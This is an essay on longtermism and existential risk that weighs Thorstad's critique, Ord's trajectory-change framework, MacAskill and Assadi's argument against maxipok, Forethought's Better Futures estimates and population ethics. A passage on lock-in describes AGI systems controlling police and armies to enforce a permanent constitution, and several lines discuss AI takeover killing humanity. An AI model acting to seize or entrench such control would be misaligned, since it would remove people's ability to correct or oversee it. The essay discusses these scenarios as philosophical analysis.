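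Settlements around other stars would be much harder to destroy, because even light would take years to travel between them. In a comment on the essay by Bentham's Bulldog, a reader called Arepo argues that this is the strongest reason to expect lasting safety.

Humanity would first have to survive until it settles space. If that takes ten centuries at a 20% risk per century, humanity has an 11% chance of surviving, and if it takes fifty, the chance is about one in 70,000. Thorstad expects it to take many millennia. At a 1% risk per century, however, humanity would have a 61% chance of surviving even fifty centuries. Space settlement is therefore a good reason to expect eventual safety if the risk before then is moderate, but not if the risk stays near 20% per century.

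#### A stable order secured by AI

Thorstad leaves aside the argument that an advanced AI, or people in control of one, might gain a permanent advantage over all rivals and use it to suppress every other threat. He thinks it raises too many questions for a single paper. *Extinction risk and longtermism* describes this as a benign "singleton", meaning a single power that nobody can challenge, and regards it as a real possibility even if it is unlikely.

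The arrival of superintelligent AI may also be a transition risk, which humanity would face only once, unlike the recurring danger from asteroids or nuclear weapons. And if superintelligent AI is impossible, it will be impossible in every century. Treating this danger as an independent risk in each century therefore exaggerates the total risk.

This distinction isn't enough by itself to imply a long future. Ord puts the risk from unaligned AI at one in ten, out of a total of one in six. If the AI risk disappeared after this century and the other risks stayed the same, the total would be about 6.7% per century, and the future would be worth only 14 centuries. The AI would also have to reduce the other risks, and keep doing so for as long as there were people to protect.

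That makes the case for prioritising existential risk depend on a more specific prediction. Another reader of the 2025 essay, mhendric, says the original argument needed only a dangerous technology and a large future. The revised argument also needs a technology that can reduce all the other dangers to almost nothing if used well. Mhendric expects this to put off many people, including funders, and anyone who doubts that superintelligence is possible has no reason to accept the revised argument.

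### A small credence in lasting safety

Thorstad's critics answer that they don't have to show that the time of perils is real. It is enough to think that it might be. Suppose someone gives a 99% probability to a constant 20% risk and a 1% probability to two dangerous centuries followed by a risk of one in a million. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 0.1v in the first case and about 16,000v in the second, so its expected value is

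0.99 × 0.1v + 0.01 × 16,000v ≈ 160v.

Nearly all of this comes from the unlikely case. That case would contribute less than 0.1v only if its probability were below about one in 160,000, and someone who is uncertain about the next thousand years of technology and politics can't easily justify a probability that low.

*Extinction risk and longtermism* suggests a probability of 5% or 10% that something will secure humanity's long-term survival. Its author admits this is a subjective judgement, but feels confident that 0.5% would be too low. If so, the reply doesn't rely on very small probabilities, so we don't need to settle here whether tiny chances should ever decide what people do.

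Uncertainty about the risk has a similar effect even if the true rate never changes. The Stern Review, a British government report on climate change, used an extinction risk of 0.1% a year. At that rate the chance of surviving 10,000 years is less than one in 22,000. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng thought the figure was at least ten times too high, and at 0.01% a year the chance is 37%. If the two figures are equally credible, the overall chance of surviving is about 18%. Averaging the two *rates* first would wrongly give only 0.4%. Over long periods the overall chance depends almost entirely on the lower rate, because humanity is very unlikely to survive at the higher one.

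*Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* applies this kind of reasoning to both objections about later risk. Bentham's Bulldog supposes there is a 10% chance that near-zero risk is possible, and a 10% chance that humanity would avoid every other disaster before getting there. Together these make preventing a catastrophe 100 times less valuable than if success guaranteed a safe future. When the possible future contains 10^52 lives, a factor of 100 makes no practical difference. For Thorstad to be right, the probability of a very large future would have to fall about as fast as its size increases. Anyone who has doubts about that should still expect large futures to dominate the expected value.

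Arepo calls this reasoning insensitive to scale. In ordinary life, larger promised rewards are usually less likely to arrive, and often so much less likely that their expected value is lower. It makes sense to discount advertisements and strangers' investment schemes in this way, because the person making the offer chooses the size of the reward. Nobody chose the physical capacity of the Solar System, so it is less clear why the same discount should apply there.

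A better reply is that the 1% has to be the probability of permanent safety, because the calculation needs the risk to fall to one in a million and stay there. If the risk instead falls to almost nothing but returns to 20% for one century in every hundred, perhaps because of a new weapon or a reckless government, the safe period is worth about 500v rather than a million v. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth is then worth 8v, so a 1% credence in this version adds only 0.08v. A person could think it quite likely that the present dangers will pass and still consider permanent safety very unlikely, since new dangerous technologies and careless leaders will still appear after the next few centuries.

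So the 1% needs to rest on an argument about what would keep the risk low, rather than on a general feeling that anything might happen. The species' history offers some support, because the natural risk was low for at least 200,000 years and a return to low risk would not be strange. But the weapons that ended that period will still be possible to build. Settling other stars and establishing a stable order under AI are the two proposals that would address this directly, since either would make humanity hard to destroy whatever anyone invented. It seems too confident to put their combined chance below one in a thousand. Even at one in a thousand, a two-century peril followed by a risk of one in a million gives 16v.

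Thorstad also stresses that his objections compound. The case for reducing risk might still hold if later risk cut its value by a factor of 100, but the possibility of shrinking populations may cut it by another factor of 100, and doubts about ethics or about whether the project works may cut it further. How much this matters depends on the initial estimate of future lives. Bentham's Bulldog takes an estimate of 10^30, gives it a 1% chance of being right and allows a factor of 100 for each of Thorstad's two main lines of objection. That leaves 10^24 expected lives, so lowering the risk by one in a billion saves 10^15 of them. If we start instead with Greaves and MacAskill's figure of 10^14 lives for a humanity that never leaves the Earth, the same two factors of 100 leave 10^10 expected lives, and lowering the risk by one in a billion saves ten.

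## Improving the long-run future in ways other than preventing catastrophe

A civilisation that survives could still have a much better or worse future, and some of that difference could last as long as the civilisation does. In 2013 the philosopher Nick Beckstead amended Bostrom's argument about astronomical waste for this reason. Bostrom had compared reducing existential risk with faster technological progress and with ordinary good works, but not with other lasting changes, such as better values or institutions that every later generation inherits. Beckstead concluded that what matters most is how people's actions change the path of civilisation, and that preventing a catastrophe is only one way to change it.

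Beckstead used history to consider which changes might last. If Thomas Edison had not invented the light bulb, someone else would have, so he only made electric light arrive sooner. The American constitution depended much more on the people who happened to write it, and it has stayed in force partly because it is hard to amend. Few people could have foreseen effects like these in detail. Beckstead therefore suggested that anyone worried about the far future should take broad work, such as improving education, science and politics, more seriously.

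In a written reply, Bostrom said that weakening a principle makes it safer, but that a principle weakened to "do what is best" is useless. He pointed out that existential catastrophe already includes getting permanently stuck in a very bad state, so the concept covers the worst changes of trajectory. He thought the concept most useful if likely futures are either very good or very bad, and he suggested that many fairly good civilisations would approach the best possible path over time. But he granted that global values and coordination might vary by degrees and have a correspondingly gradual effect on the outcome. He and Beckstead therefore disagreed more about which futures are likely than about ethics.

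*Past and future trajectory changes* uses "trajectory change" more narrowly than Beckstead did, to mean lasting improvements that don't work by preventing an existential catastrophe. The narrower meaning makes it easier to compare work on trajectory changes with work on preventing existential catastrophe, because under Beckstead's wider meaning the latter also counts as work on trajectory changes.

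### Four ways to change the curve

In *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, Ord compares lasting changes by plotting the value of civilisation as a curve over time. If v is the value humanity produces in a year and its future lasts τ years, the value of the whole future is the area under the curve, v̄τ, where v̄ is the average of v over the whole period. This works only for theories on which value arises at particular times and adds up across them, so it excludes, for example, judging history by the average wellbeing of everyone who ever lives.

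Ord describes four simple ways to alter the curve. An *advancement* moves it to the left, so everything happens a little sooner. A *speed-up* compresses it, so humanity does in 100 years what would have taken 101, and in 1,000 what would have taken 1,010. A *gain* raises v by the same amount at every time, and an *enhancement* raises it by the same proportion.

Suppose the future lasts a million years, and the value humanity produces rises steadily from 1 unit a year now to 100 units a year over the next thousand years, then stays there. The total is about 100 million units. The table applies Ord's formulas to this case. In it, v₀ is the value per year now, v_end is the value per year at the end, δ is the size of a shift, and γ is the factor of a speed-up or increase.

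| Change | Formula for the value added | Units added in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Advancement of one year, end date fixed | (v_end − v₀)δ | 99 |
| Advancement of one year, end comes sooner too | −v₀δ | −1 |
| Speed-up of 1%, end date fixed | (v_end − v̄)(1 − 1/γ)τ | 490 |
| Speed-up of 1%, end comes sooner too | −v̄(1 − 1/γ)τ | −990,000 |
| Gain of 1 unit a year | δτ | 1 million |
| Enhancement of 1% | (γ − 1)v̄τ | 1 million |
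| Chance of survival raised from 80% to 81% | (γ − 1)v̄τ | 1.25 million |

An advancement skips a year at today's level. If something outside human control fixes the end date, such as the death of the Sun, humanity gets an extra year at the final level in exchange. But human activity might cause the end, for example through a technology that kills everyone soon after its invention. In that case, faster progress would bring the end forward as well, and humanity would just lose a year. Ord, in *On the Value of Advancing Progress*, concludes that people know too little about how humanity will end to rely on the usual case for general progress. He allows that an advancement might still help if it let humanity skip some of the danger in the year it removes.

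An advancement is also worth the same however long the future lasts. If the future in the example lasted a billion years, a one-year advancement would still add 99 units, while a 1% enhancement would add a thousand times as much as before. The value of reducing existential risk follows the same formula as that of an enhancement because both multiply the value of the whole future. At an 80% chance of survival, making the whole future 1% better is worth as much as raising that chance by 0.8 percentage points.

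Real enhancements are hard to find. If other people would have made the same improvement later, the benefit lasts only until then. In the example, a reform that makes life 1% better adds about 22 units instead of a million if someone else would have achieved it 200 years later. Ord thinks this is a serious problem for many proposed enhancements. Preventing an existential catastrophe avoids most of this problem, because by definition nobody can reverse such a catastrophe.

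MacAskill's 2022 book *What We Owe the Future* proposes a similar test. The test covers how much better or worse a change makes the world while it lasts (significance), how long it lasts (persistence), and whether it would have happened anyway (contingency). A change has great long-run value only if it does well on all three. Edison's light bulb was significant and has lasted, but someone else would probably have invented one anyway.

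### The 2026 case against maxipok

In *Beyond Existential Risk*, William MacAskill and Guive Assadi argue that Bostrom's maxipok rule can lead people to choose the wrong policy even if the far future is what matters most. They compare an action x with a baseline b, such as wasting the money. P_x is the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe if someone takes action x, and K_x is the expected value of the future if x is taken and no catastrophe happens. P_b and K_b are the same quantities for the baseline. If a catastrophe leaves a future worth nothing, the action changes expected value by

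ΔEV = (P_x − P_b)K_b + P_x(K_x − K_b).

The first term is the action's "existential impact", the value it adds by changing the chance of catastrophe. The second is its "trajectory impact", the value it adds by changing how good a surviving civilisation will be.

Their main example is a choice about world government. Advanced biological weapons have given small terrorist groups the means to kill everyone. A strong world government would cut the risk of extinction from such an attack this century from 1% to 0%. It would also permanently reduce cultural diversity and increase authoritarian control, making the future 5% less valuable at every later time. If K_b is 1, then K_x is 0.95, and

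ΔEV = (1 − 0.99) × 1 + 1 × (0.95 − 1) = 0.01 − 0.05 = −0.04.

Maxipok favours the world government although it lowers the expected value of the future by 4% of K_b. With these numbers, the government would be worth having only if the extinction risk were above 5%.

The example depends on the danger lasting only one century. If the same 1% risk returned in every century without a world government, humanity would have a 94.1% chance of surviving six centuries. A future certain to keep 95% of its value would be better than that, and its advantage would grow with each further century. So the example refutes maxipok as a rule without exceptions, but it doesn't show that trading a little quality for lasting safety is usually a mistake.

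A few exceptions wouldn't make maxipok a bad rule of thumb. MacAskill and Assadi therefore test the weaker claim that, in the decisions that matter most for the far future, an action close to the best overall will also be close to the best at reducing existential risk. For example, an action that achieves 90% of the greatest possible total benefit might have to achieve at least 88% of the greatest possible reduction in risk.

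That would be true if almost every possible future were either nearly worthless or very good, and no one could produce a future in between. MacAskill and Assadi call this assumption Dichotomy. If it holds, and people can change the odds of each kind of future, then improving a future within either kind makes little difference. Their objection to maxipok therefore depends on whether Dichotomy is plausible.

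### Whether futures are either near-worthless or near-best

One reason to accept Dichotomy is Bostrom's suggestion that good societies converge. Any civilisation decent enough to achieve 1% of the possible value might keep improving until it achieved 90%. MacAskill and Assadi reply with the case of an immortal dictator who controls the world. The dictator might find out what is good and not care, or might avoid moral arguments for fear of being persuaded. The value of this future would depend on what the dictator happened to want, which could be almost anything.

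Economics provides a better argument for convergence. People benefit less and less from spending on themselves as they grow richer, but someone who wants to do good can always do more good with more money. A very rich person with even a weak concern for others would therefore spend almost everything on good causes. If future people are extremely rich and few of them are completely selfish, most of the universe's resources would go to moral aims.

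The argument fails if some selfish wants are also unlimited. A person might want to own as many galaxies as possible, and if many people each want to be the richest person alive, no amount of wealth will satisfy them all. Moral aims can also be mistaken. For example, devout rulers might fill the galaxy with temples to a god who doesn't exist. Great wealth makes people likely to pursue their ideals, but what they achieve depends on which ideals they have, and people today may be able to influence those ideals.

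#### An upper limit on value

Another defence is that value has a ceiling, and most surviving civilisations would come close to it. MacAskill and Assadi describe a "common-sense utopia", in which a hundred billion people live free and wonderfully happy lives on an unspoiled Earth, or elsewhere if they choose. Few people would give up a guarantee of this for a 0.1% chance of something better and a 99.9% chance of painless extinction. This suggests the utopia has a large share of the greatest possible value. A ceiling would also prevent tiny chances of enormous value from deciding every choice.

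But the ceiling would have to be low enough for most surviving civilisations to get near it, yet high enough that the world isn't near it already, since otherwise there would be little left to gain by surviving. If many alien civilisations exist, humanity can change the total value only slightly, and a curve that levels off is almost straight over such a short stretch, so a person who accepts a ceiling would make much the same choices as someone who doesn't.

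A more serious problem is that the badness of suffering doesn't seem to have a similar limit. A hell ten times as large seems roughly ten times as bad, even if a utopia ten times as large may not seem ten times as good. Suppose one star system is enough for a nearly perfect future, while a hell could fill all 10^22 star systems within reach. A chance of more than one in 10^22 of that hell would then outweigh the possible good, and human survival would have negative expected value. Anyone who defends maxipok by claiming that the value of the future has a low upper limit has to explain why this doesn't make extinction desirable.

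#### The best uses of resources

Dichotomy could also hold because the best use of matter and energy is far better than nearly all others. MacAskill and Assadi call this best use "valorium". If pleasure is the only good, valorium might be whatever computer hardware produces the most pleasure per unit of energy. A civilisation that made valorium would have an enormously good future, while one that made anything else would produce less than a thousandth as much value from the same resources.

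We have to compare the best use of resources with what a civilisation is likely to make. Nearly all possible arrangements of matter are worthless, but that is a bad reason to believe that the best use is far better than the others, because future people won't choose arrangements at random. General Motors makes cars even though nearly all ways of arranging metal fail to make one.

The evidence on whether the best experiences are far more intense than ordinary ones is thin and mixed. Bertrand Russell wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of the joy of love. In one survey, over half the respondents rated their most intense experience at least twice as intense as their second most intense. But the felt strength of light, sound and weight rises only with the logarithm of the physical stimulus, and pleasure may work in a similar way.

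People's choices are also evidence against extreme differences. Someone might be offered a choice between ten years as good as the best moments of their life and three days of the best experience physically possible, followed by almost ten years of feeling neither good nor bad. Ten years is about 1,200 times as long as three days, so someone who prefers the first option is treating the best possible experience as less than about 1,200 times as good as the best human one. But nobody has had the best possible experience, and people didn't evolve to be happy. MacAskill and Assadi remain undecided about valorium, which is reasonable given this evidence.

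#### Divided resources and uncertainty

Even if valorium exists, different groups may control different parts of the universe. If those who want to produce it hold 30% of the resources and everyone else produces almost nothing of value, the future is worth about 30% of the best possible one. If the chance of survival is 80%, raising their share from 30% to 31% is worth as much as raising the chance of survival by about 2.7 percentage points. The same applies if good societies converge but some societies don't start out good enough to do so. This is the most convincing objection to Dichotomy because it doesn't depend on whether valorium exists, only on future people disagreeing about values and sharing power.

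The other general objection is that a person who is unsure whether Dichotomy is true should average over both possibilities, and the average includes many futures of middling value. In the world-government example, suppose there is an even chance that the society would reach a near-best state anyway, so that the 5% loss would not occur. The expected loss is then 2.5%, which is still more than the 1% gain in safety.

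Averaging works differently if more is at stake when Dichotomy is true. Someone might think valorium is unlikely to be a thousand times better than other goods, but still let that possibility guide their decisions because the stakes would be so high. MacAskill and Assadi answer that the same reasoning would give even more weight to the theory that valorium is 100,000 times better, and more still to the theory that it is ten billion times better. The expected value would then have no finite limit. This is a good reason for suspicion, but it is an awkward argument for longtermists because the expected size of the future also comes mostly from unlikely, extreme cases, as Newberry's estimate of 10^30 future lives showed. Anyone who accepts that reasoning about population needs to explain why it fails for theories of value.

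### How much room there is for improvement

Before the 2026 paper, MacAskill and others had made a more quantitative case in *Better Futures*, a 2025 essay series from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to very advanced AI. The series approximates the value of the future as S × F. S, for "surviving", is the chance of getting through this century without a catastrophe that leaves the future almost worthless. F, for "flourishing", is the expected value of the future if humanity survives, as a fraction of the best future it could feasibly achieve.

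*Introducing Better Futures* (MacAskill, 2025) uses an 80% chance of avoiding catastrophe (S) and assumes that surviving futures achieve, on average, 10% of the best feasible value (F), figures which MacAskill says are close to his own views. Removing all the risk of catastrophe would add 2% of the best feasible value (0.2 × 0.1). Making every surviving future as good as possible would add 72% (0.8 × 0.9), or 36 times as much. Raising F from 10% to 12.5% would do as much good as making survival certain.

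The factor of 36 compares solving each problem completely, or solving the same fraction of each. Raising F by one percentage point is only eight times as valuable as raising S by one percentage point. Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025) gives both comparisons for a range of assumptions.

| Chance of surviving (S) | Value if humanity survives (F) | F compared with S, one percentage point each | F compared with S, same fraction of each shortfall |
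|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 50% | 1.3 times | 1.9 times |
| 80% | 10% | 8 times | 36 times |
| 95% | 5% | 19 times | 361 times |
| 99% | 1% | 99 times | 9,801 times |

A low value for F doesn't mean that life would be bad. *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* points out that today's world with all its pain removed might achieve only a tiny fraction of what is possible, and people could still be very happy in it. This causes a problem for the model, because Forethought counts a future as near-worthless if its value is within a thousandth of zero, on a scale where the best feasible future is one. A pleasant world that achieved a ten-thousandth of the possible value would therefore count as a failure to survive. The estimate of S, like that of F, depends on how good one thinks the best futures could be.

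Forethought also argues that worlds in which someone has to prevent a catastrophe are probably badly run in other ways. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a well-run world has a 2% risk of catastrophe and an F of 19%, while a badly run one has a 38% risk and an F of 1%. If each is equally likely beforehand, a catastrophe that only outside help could stop is 95% likely to be in the badly run world. The worlds people save then have an expected F of 1.9%, compared with an average of 10%, so saving them is worth about a fifth as much as it first seemed. The effect could also run the other way, because if software can become extremely efficient, AI may be both more dangerous and able to produce much more value from the same resources.

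The size of a problem is not enough to decide where to spend money, because a larger problem may be harder to solve. Forethought roughly guesses that flourishing is 10 to 100 times more neglected than survival, but also 10 to 100 times harder to influence per unit of effort. These factors roughly cancel. Forethought also estimates that the problem of flourishing is about 100 times larger, so taken literally, its figures would make a further dollar for flourishing about 100 times as valuable as one for survival. The series claims only that the two kinds of work are roughly comparable in value, which suggests limited confidence in these estimates.

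### How values and institutions could become permanent

The comparison matters only if people can change F in a way that lasts. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) argues that past institutions changed largely because rulers died, couldn't fully control what their successors believed, and faced rivals and new inventions. Technology might remove each of these causes, so institutions could eventually settle into a lasting state even though they have changed unpredictably in the past.

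The most detailed proposal involves artificial general intelligence, or AGI, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Forethought takes it from a paper by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman. Suppose one country, company or alliance dominates the world and wants its constitution to last. It could:

- build an AGI that understands the constitution and has enforcing it as its goal;
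- give that AGI control over the police and army, including the power to stop anyone from building machines that don't obey the constitution;
- keep copies in many places, so that no accident or attack destroys them all;
- restart an original copy from time to time to check that the working versions haven't drifted from their purpose.

The last step would be like bringing back James Madison whenever American judges disagreed about what he meant. Rivals could use the same method to enforce a treaty, provided each could inspect the other's machines. But the plan requires AI that reliably keeps the goals its makers intended. Someone who doubts that such AI is possible has less reason to fear a permanent constitution and more reason to fear AI takeover.

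Power might also last because rulers could live indefinitely, either in their own bodies or as software copies. If people could design their successors, whether machines or children, they could give them the values that prevailed at the time. A dictatorship of this kind might not need secret police, because its citizens would sincerely approve of it. People might even make their own beliefs permanent. A religious believer, for example, could choose a brain alteration that made doubt impossible.

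Influencing how space is first divided is another way to improve the long-run future. Star systems may be easy to defend, since attackers would have to cross enormous distances and defenders could surround themselves with dust or threaten to destroy whatever the attackers wanted. Groups might then keep what they first acquired for as long as they liked. A first come, first served rule would benefit the groups that were strongest when settlement began, and an auction would favour the richest. Forethought thinks settlement could begin soon after AGI, because launching small probes to every reachable galaxy might take only minutes or hours of the Sun's energy output. Thorstad expects settlement to take many millennia, and if he is right, present work on space law would be much less useful.

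A government could gain permanent control in stages. If it were secure for ten years, it could use that time to secure another twenty, and those twenty to secure forty more. If it reached AGI in that time, its temporary control could become permanent. Choices made well before AGI exists could therefore matter, including whether powerful countries remain democracies.

MacAskill and Assadi think lock-in this century is at least as likely as extinction, which is a modest claim if extinction is as unlikely as the superforecasters' 1% estimate suggests. Forethought expects this century to settle about a third of the uncertainty about how valuable the future will be, mostly through events other than extinction or AI takeover. No calculation supports that figure. Holden Karnofsky, who has also argued that this century may fix the long-run future, admits in *Weak point in most important century lock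 in* that his main discussion of lock-in is "pretty hand-wavy".

### Doubts about whether the changes would last

The economist Robin Hanson accepts that the long run matters but doubts these mechanisms. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, his review of the 2022 book, he points out that firms, cities and nations can last indefinitely and still change their values. Software can too, and it tends to decay as the systems around it change. Immortal beings can compete with one another, so immortality doesn't bring world domination. Even a power that controlled the Earth might meet alien rivals in about a billion years.

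Forethought's proposal answers part of this objection, because nobody has ever been able to restart a nation from an original copy and compare the two. It doesn't address Hanson's doubt that one group will gain enough of a lead to control everyone else, which he thinks would take an extremely fast jump in AI ability. Space settlement could preserve several sets of values without a single ruler, but only if defenders keep their advantage as weapons improve, and on Earth no such advantage has lasted. The objection about aliens is weaker, since a change that lasts a billion years is still worth a great deal even if aliens then end it.

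Some people conclude that only extinction has effects that don't fade. MacAskill and Assadi reply that this wouldn't justify maxipok, because an AI takeover might kill every human and leave a growing civilisation of machines. If nobody can say which civilisations will be better in the long run, nobody has a long-run reason to prefer the human one. People who consider AI takeover an existential catastrophe are already judging the quality of the far future. They could still say that they can compare human and machine civilisations more confidently than they can compare one human government with another, but that is a difference of degree.

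Extinction may also be less final than it looks. Forethought estimates that if humans died out and most other mammals survived, there is a more than 50% chance that another species would eventually build a civilisation. It gives about even odds that aliens would settle this part of the universe if no civilisation from Earth did. If both chances are 50% and independent, the region stays empty only a quarter of the time. Preventing human extinction would then be worth about 75% less than it first appears, assuming the replacements would be as good as humans. Greaves and MacAskill had treated extinction as the clearest example of a persistent state, and these estimates make it a less distinctive one. Both probabilities are guesses, though, and someone who thinks intelligence is very rare can reasonably hold that preventing extinction keeps most of its original value.

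### Doubts about steering

MacAskill thinks the strongest argument against work on flourishing is that it is hard to make progress. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* accepts that the case for this work "stands or falls" with the concrete actions available, and it describes the actions it lists as only potential ones.

Improvements of this kind will probably be hard to achieve. One company or foundation can stockpile protective equipment against a pandemic, while rules for space or for the rights of digital minds would need many governments to agree. Most people already want to avoid being killed, and Forethought estimates that Americans would be willing to pay over $1 trillion for a reduction of a tenth of a percentage point in the risk of a catastrophe that kills them all. But few people care what happens in distant galaxies, and some might oppose rights for digital minds because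 they would lose out. Some of the decisions are also so far off that early work may be irrelevant, or advanced AI may do it better.

Forethought replies that work on AI takeover looked just as hopeless a decade ago, and that research and new organisations made it practical. This is encouraging, but people mostly remember the fields that succeeded. It is also fair to ask how well anyone can influence existential risk. A reader of Forethought's *Against Maxipok*, a summary of the 2026 paper, objects that people can't agree whether to slow AI down or to build it before someone less careful does. If so, uncertainty about which direction is better affects work on existential risk as well as other efforts to improve the long-run future.

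Disagreement about values is also a bigger problem for trajectory changes than for preventing extinction. People with very different ideals can all want humanity to survive. But a campaign to spread one set of values would compete with campaigns for others, and if it won, its mistakes might last forever. Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* strengthens this worry by arguing that most plausible moral theories are "fussy", meaning that only a narrow range of futures would achieve most of the possible value, so a small moral mistake could lose nearly all of it.

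However, a narrow target isn't necessarily unlikely to be hit. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) points out that very few ways of shaping metal produce an aeroplane, but aeroplanes are common because engineers set out to build them. Unlike engineers, moral reformers can't test a design and see it fail, which makes it more important that future people are free to change course.

MacAskill recommends aiming for "viatopia", a condition in which existential risk is low, many moral views can flourish, and society can still work towards the best futures, whatever they are. Beyond Existential Risk suggests, among other measures, international treaties that expire unless governments renew them and a temporary ban on claiming resources in space, neither of which requires agreement about the ideal society. Delay would also sacrifice little. By Ord's figures, a thousand-year ban on leaving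 the Solar System would lose about 0.00002% of the reachable galaxies.

Someone would have to enforce such a ban, and Hanson warns that a central power strong enough to limit competition and protect a long period of reflection could itself fix the world's values permanently. In the book Hanson quotes, MacAskill acknowledges a "lock-in paradox", that people may need to make some institutions permanent to stop worse ones from becoming so. A treaty that expires carries much less of this risk than a world government, but a determined country could ignore it much more easily.

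## Whether the absence of future people is a loss

Nearly all the people counted in the expected-value argument have not been born. On Bostrom's smallest estimate, 10^16 lives would be lost if humanity went extinct. But if a life that never starts is no loss, the only losses would be the 8 billion people alive now and whatever they care about. That is still a strong reason to prevent extinction, but the number of lives lost is over a million times smaller.

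*The Asymmetry, Uncertainty, and the Long Term* (Thomas, 2019) compares a future containing 10^20 flourishing people with one containing nobody. Shifting a one-in-a-billion chance from the empty future to the full one adds 10^-9 × 10^20 = 10^11 expected lives, over ten times the present population. If all these lives count equally, that tiny change would justify destroying all the wellbeing of everyone now alive. Rights might forbid this even if it made the world better, but many people doubt that it would make the world better.

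### How each view ranks extinction

To separate the absence of future people from the harm to present ones, suppose that extinction harms nobody alive today. The 8 billion people alive now live out their lives with a wellbeing of 10, on a scale where 0 is a life neither good nor bad for the person living it. In one case, Extinction, they have no children. In the other, Survival, 10^20 people come after them, each with a wellbeing of 8.

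On the total view, Survival is better by 8 × 10^20 units. Parfit's best-known objection to this view is that enough extra people can make up for any loss in quality of life. A world of 10 billion people at level 100 has a total of 10^12, and a world of two trillion people with lives barely worth living, at level 1, has twice that. The total view therefore ranks the second world higher, which Parfit called the repugnant conclusion. Some philosophers accept it because the alternatives conflict with other strong intuitions. Gustaf Arrhenius has published theorems meant to prove that every theory conflicts with some strong intuition, though Thomas (2018) argues in *Some possibilities in population axiology* that they do not prove this. Nobody in Survival has a life barely worth living, so a person can reject the repugnant conclusion and still prefer Survival.

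Critical-level views avoid the repugnant conclusion by counting an extra life as an improvement only if its wellbeing is above some positive threshold. With a threshold of 5, each later person adds 3 units and Survival is far better. With a threshold of 9, each later person subtracts 1 and Extinction is better by 10^20 units, even though all the later people would have had good lives. Such views also have the ugly result that adding a few people with lives worth living can be worse than adding one person with a miserable life. With a threshold of 5, adding ten people at level 4 lowers the value of the world by 10, while adding one person at −4 lowers it by only 9.

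On the average view, the value of an outcome is the average wellbeing of the people in it. Counting only people alive from today onwards, the average is 10 in Extinction and almost exactly 8 in Survival, so Extinction is better. If the average also includes the roughly 100 billion people who have already lived, and their lives were at level 2, it is about 2.6 in Extinction and still about 8 in Survival, so Survival is better. On this view, the case for human survival can therefore depend on how happy people were in the distant past, which is hard to believe.

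Alexandrie and Eden (2023), in *Is Existential Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?*, cite a result that makes this dispute less important in practice. If there is a large enough population that our choices can't affect, the average view and similar views have much the same practical implications as views that add up the value of each life. For example, if 10^30 beings elsewhere had an average wellbeing of 2, each new person at level 8 would raise the average by about 6/10^30. The average view would then be roughly equivalent to a critical-level view with a threshold of 2.

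A strict person-affecting view counts only people who exist or will exist anyway. Present people do equally well in both outcomes, so neither is better. But this view also implies that neither outcome would be better if the 10^20 later people all lived in agony, which hardly anyone can accept.

Many people therefore hold what philosophers call the asymmetry. In Thomas's formulation, when creating extra people affects nobody else, we ought not to create them if their lives would certainly be bad, and we may but need not create them if their lives would certainly be good. The usual reason is that a person with a miserable life has a complaint against whoever created them, while someone who would have been happy but never exists has no complaint against anyone. The philosopher Johann Frick compares the asymmetry to promising. People have reason to keep the promises they make, but no reason to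 make extra promises just to keep them.

The table shows what each view favours in this example and in two variations.

| View | Original example | Survival costs each present person 1 unit | One later life in ten is at −8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | Survival | Survival | Survival |
| Critical level of 5 | Survival | Survival | Survival |
| Critical level of 9 | Extinction | Extinction | Extinction |
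| Average, counting from today | Extinction | Extinction | Extinction |
| Strict person-affecting | Neither | Extinction | Neither |
| Asymmetry, if only complaints matter | Either is allowed | Extinction | Extinction |
| Asymmetry, if good lives can justify harm | Either is allowed | Either is allowed | Either is allowed |

The last two rows differ because a reason can justify an action without requiring it. If only complaints matter, a single miserable life is enough to make extinction obligatory, however many happy people would also exist. Thomas finds this unconvincing and thinks the happiness of the others could make it permissible to create the whole population, even if nobody has a duty to. In the published version of his paper, he argues more generally that creating good lives can justify doing harm but can't require it. On that view, the present generation may make sacrifices for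 human survival but does nothing wrong if it refuses.

### The asymmetry under uncertainty

Nobody faces a certain choice between 10^20 happy people and none, so a usable theory has to deal with risk. Under one simple version of the asymmetry, people should minimise harm. The harm to a person is the most by which any other available option would have made them better off, with non-existence counted as zero. Suppose a child called Eve would almost certainly have a wonderful life, at 100, but has a tiny chance of a slightly bad one, at −1. Creating her carries some expected harm, while not creating her carries none. Since any child might have a bad life, this rule would forbid having children at all. Thomas prefers to ask whether the child's life would be good in expectation.

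The asymmetry also leads to circular rankings. In one example, Adam can live alone at wellbeing level 100 (A), live with two others who are all at 105 (B), or live at 95 while the other two are at 125 (C). B is better than A because Adam gains 5 and the others have good lives. C is better than B because the same three people have a total wellbeing of 345 instead of 315. But A is better than C because Adam gains 5 and nobody has a duty to create the other two. Ordinary expected-value theory rules out circular rankings, so it can't incorporate the asymmetry unchanged. Thomas accepts them and borrows methods from voting theory, where majorities can also prefer A to C, C to B and B to A.

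For choices between two options, Thomas shows that three principles are enough to extend a theory from certain outcomes to uncertain ones:

- For each person, all that matters is the probability of each pair of results, one under each option.
- In each possible state of the world, all that matters is how many people get each pair of results, whoever they are.
- Multiplying the number of people without changing the pattern of their interests makes no difference to the choice.

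He applies these to what he thinks is probably the most popular kind of asymmetry. Suppose one option has more people than the other. The view adds up the effect on people who exist either way, the difference in wellbeing between equal numbers of other people, and the badness of the surplus lives if they are bad, but gives no weight to surplus lives that are good. When the outcome is uncertain, it uses expected numbers and expected wellbeing instead.

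On this view, the happiness of the 10^20 later people gives nobody a reason to prevent extinction, and if preventing it would make present people at all worse off, they ought not to do it for the later people's sake. But if people will live in the far future anyway, raising their wellbeing from 8 to 9 is worth 10^20 units. So someone who accepts this kind of asymmetry could agree with strong longtermists about the importance of the far future, but work only on making civilisation better if it survives.

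The average view has a similar result under Thomas's principles, which turn it into a rule to maximise expected total wellbeing divided by the expected number of people. In the example, this ratio is almost exactly 8 whether the chance of survival is 50% or 90%, because the future population is so large that it dominates both totals. Improving later lives to level 9 raises the ratio by nearly 1 in either case.

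### Different futures, different people

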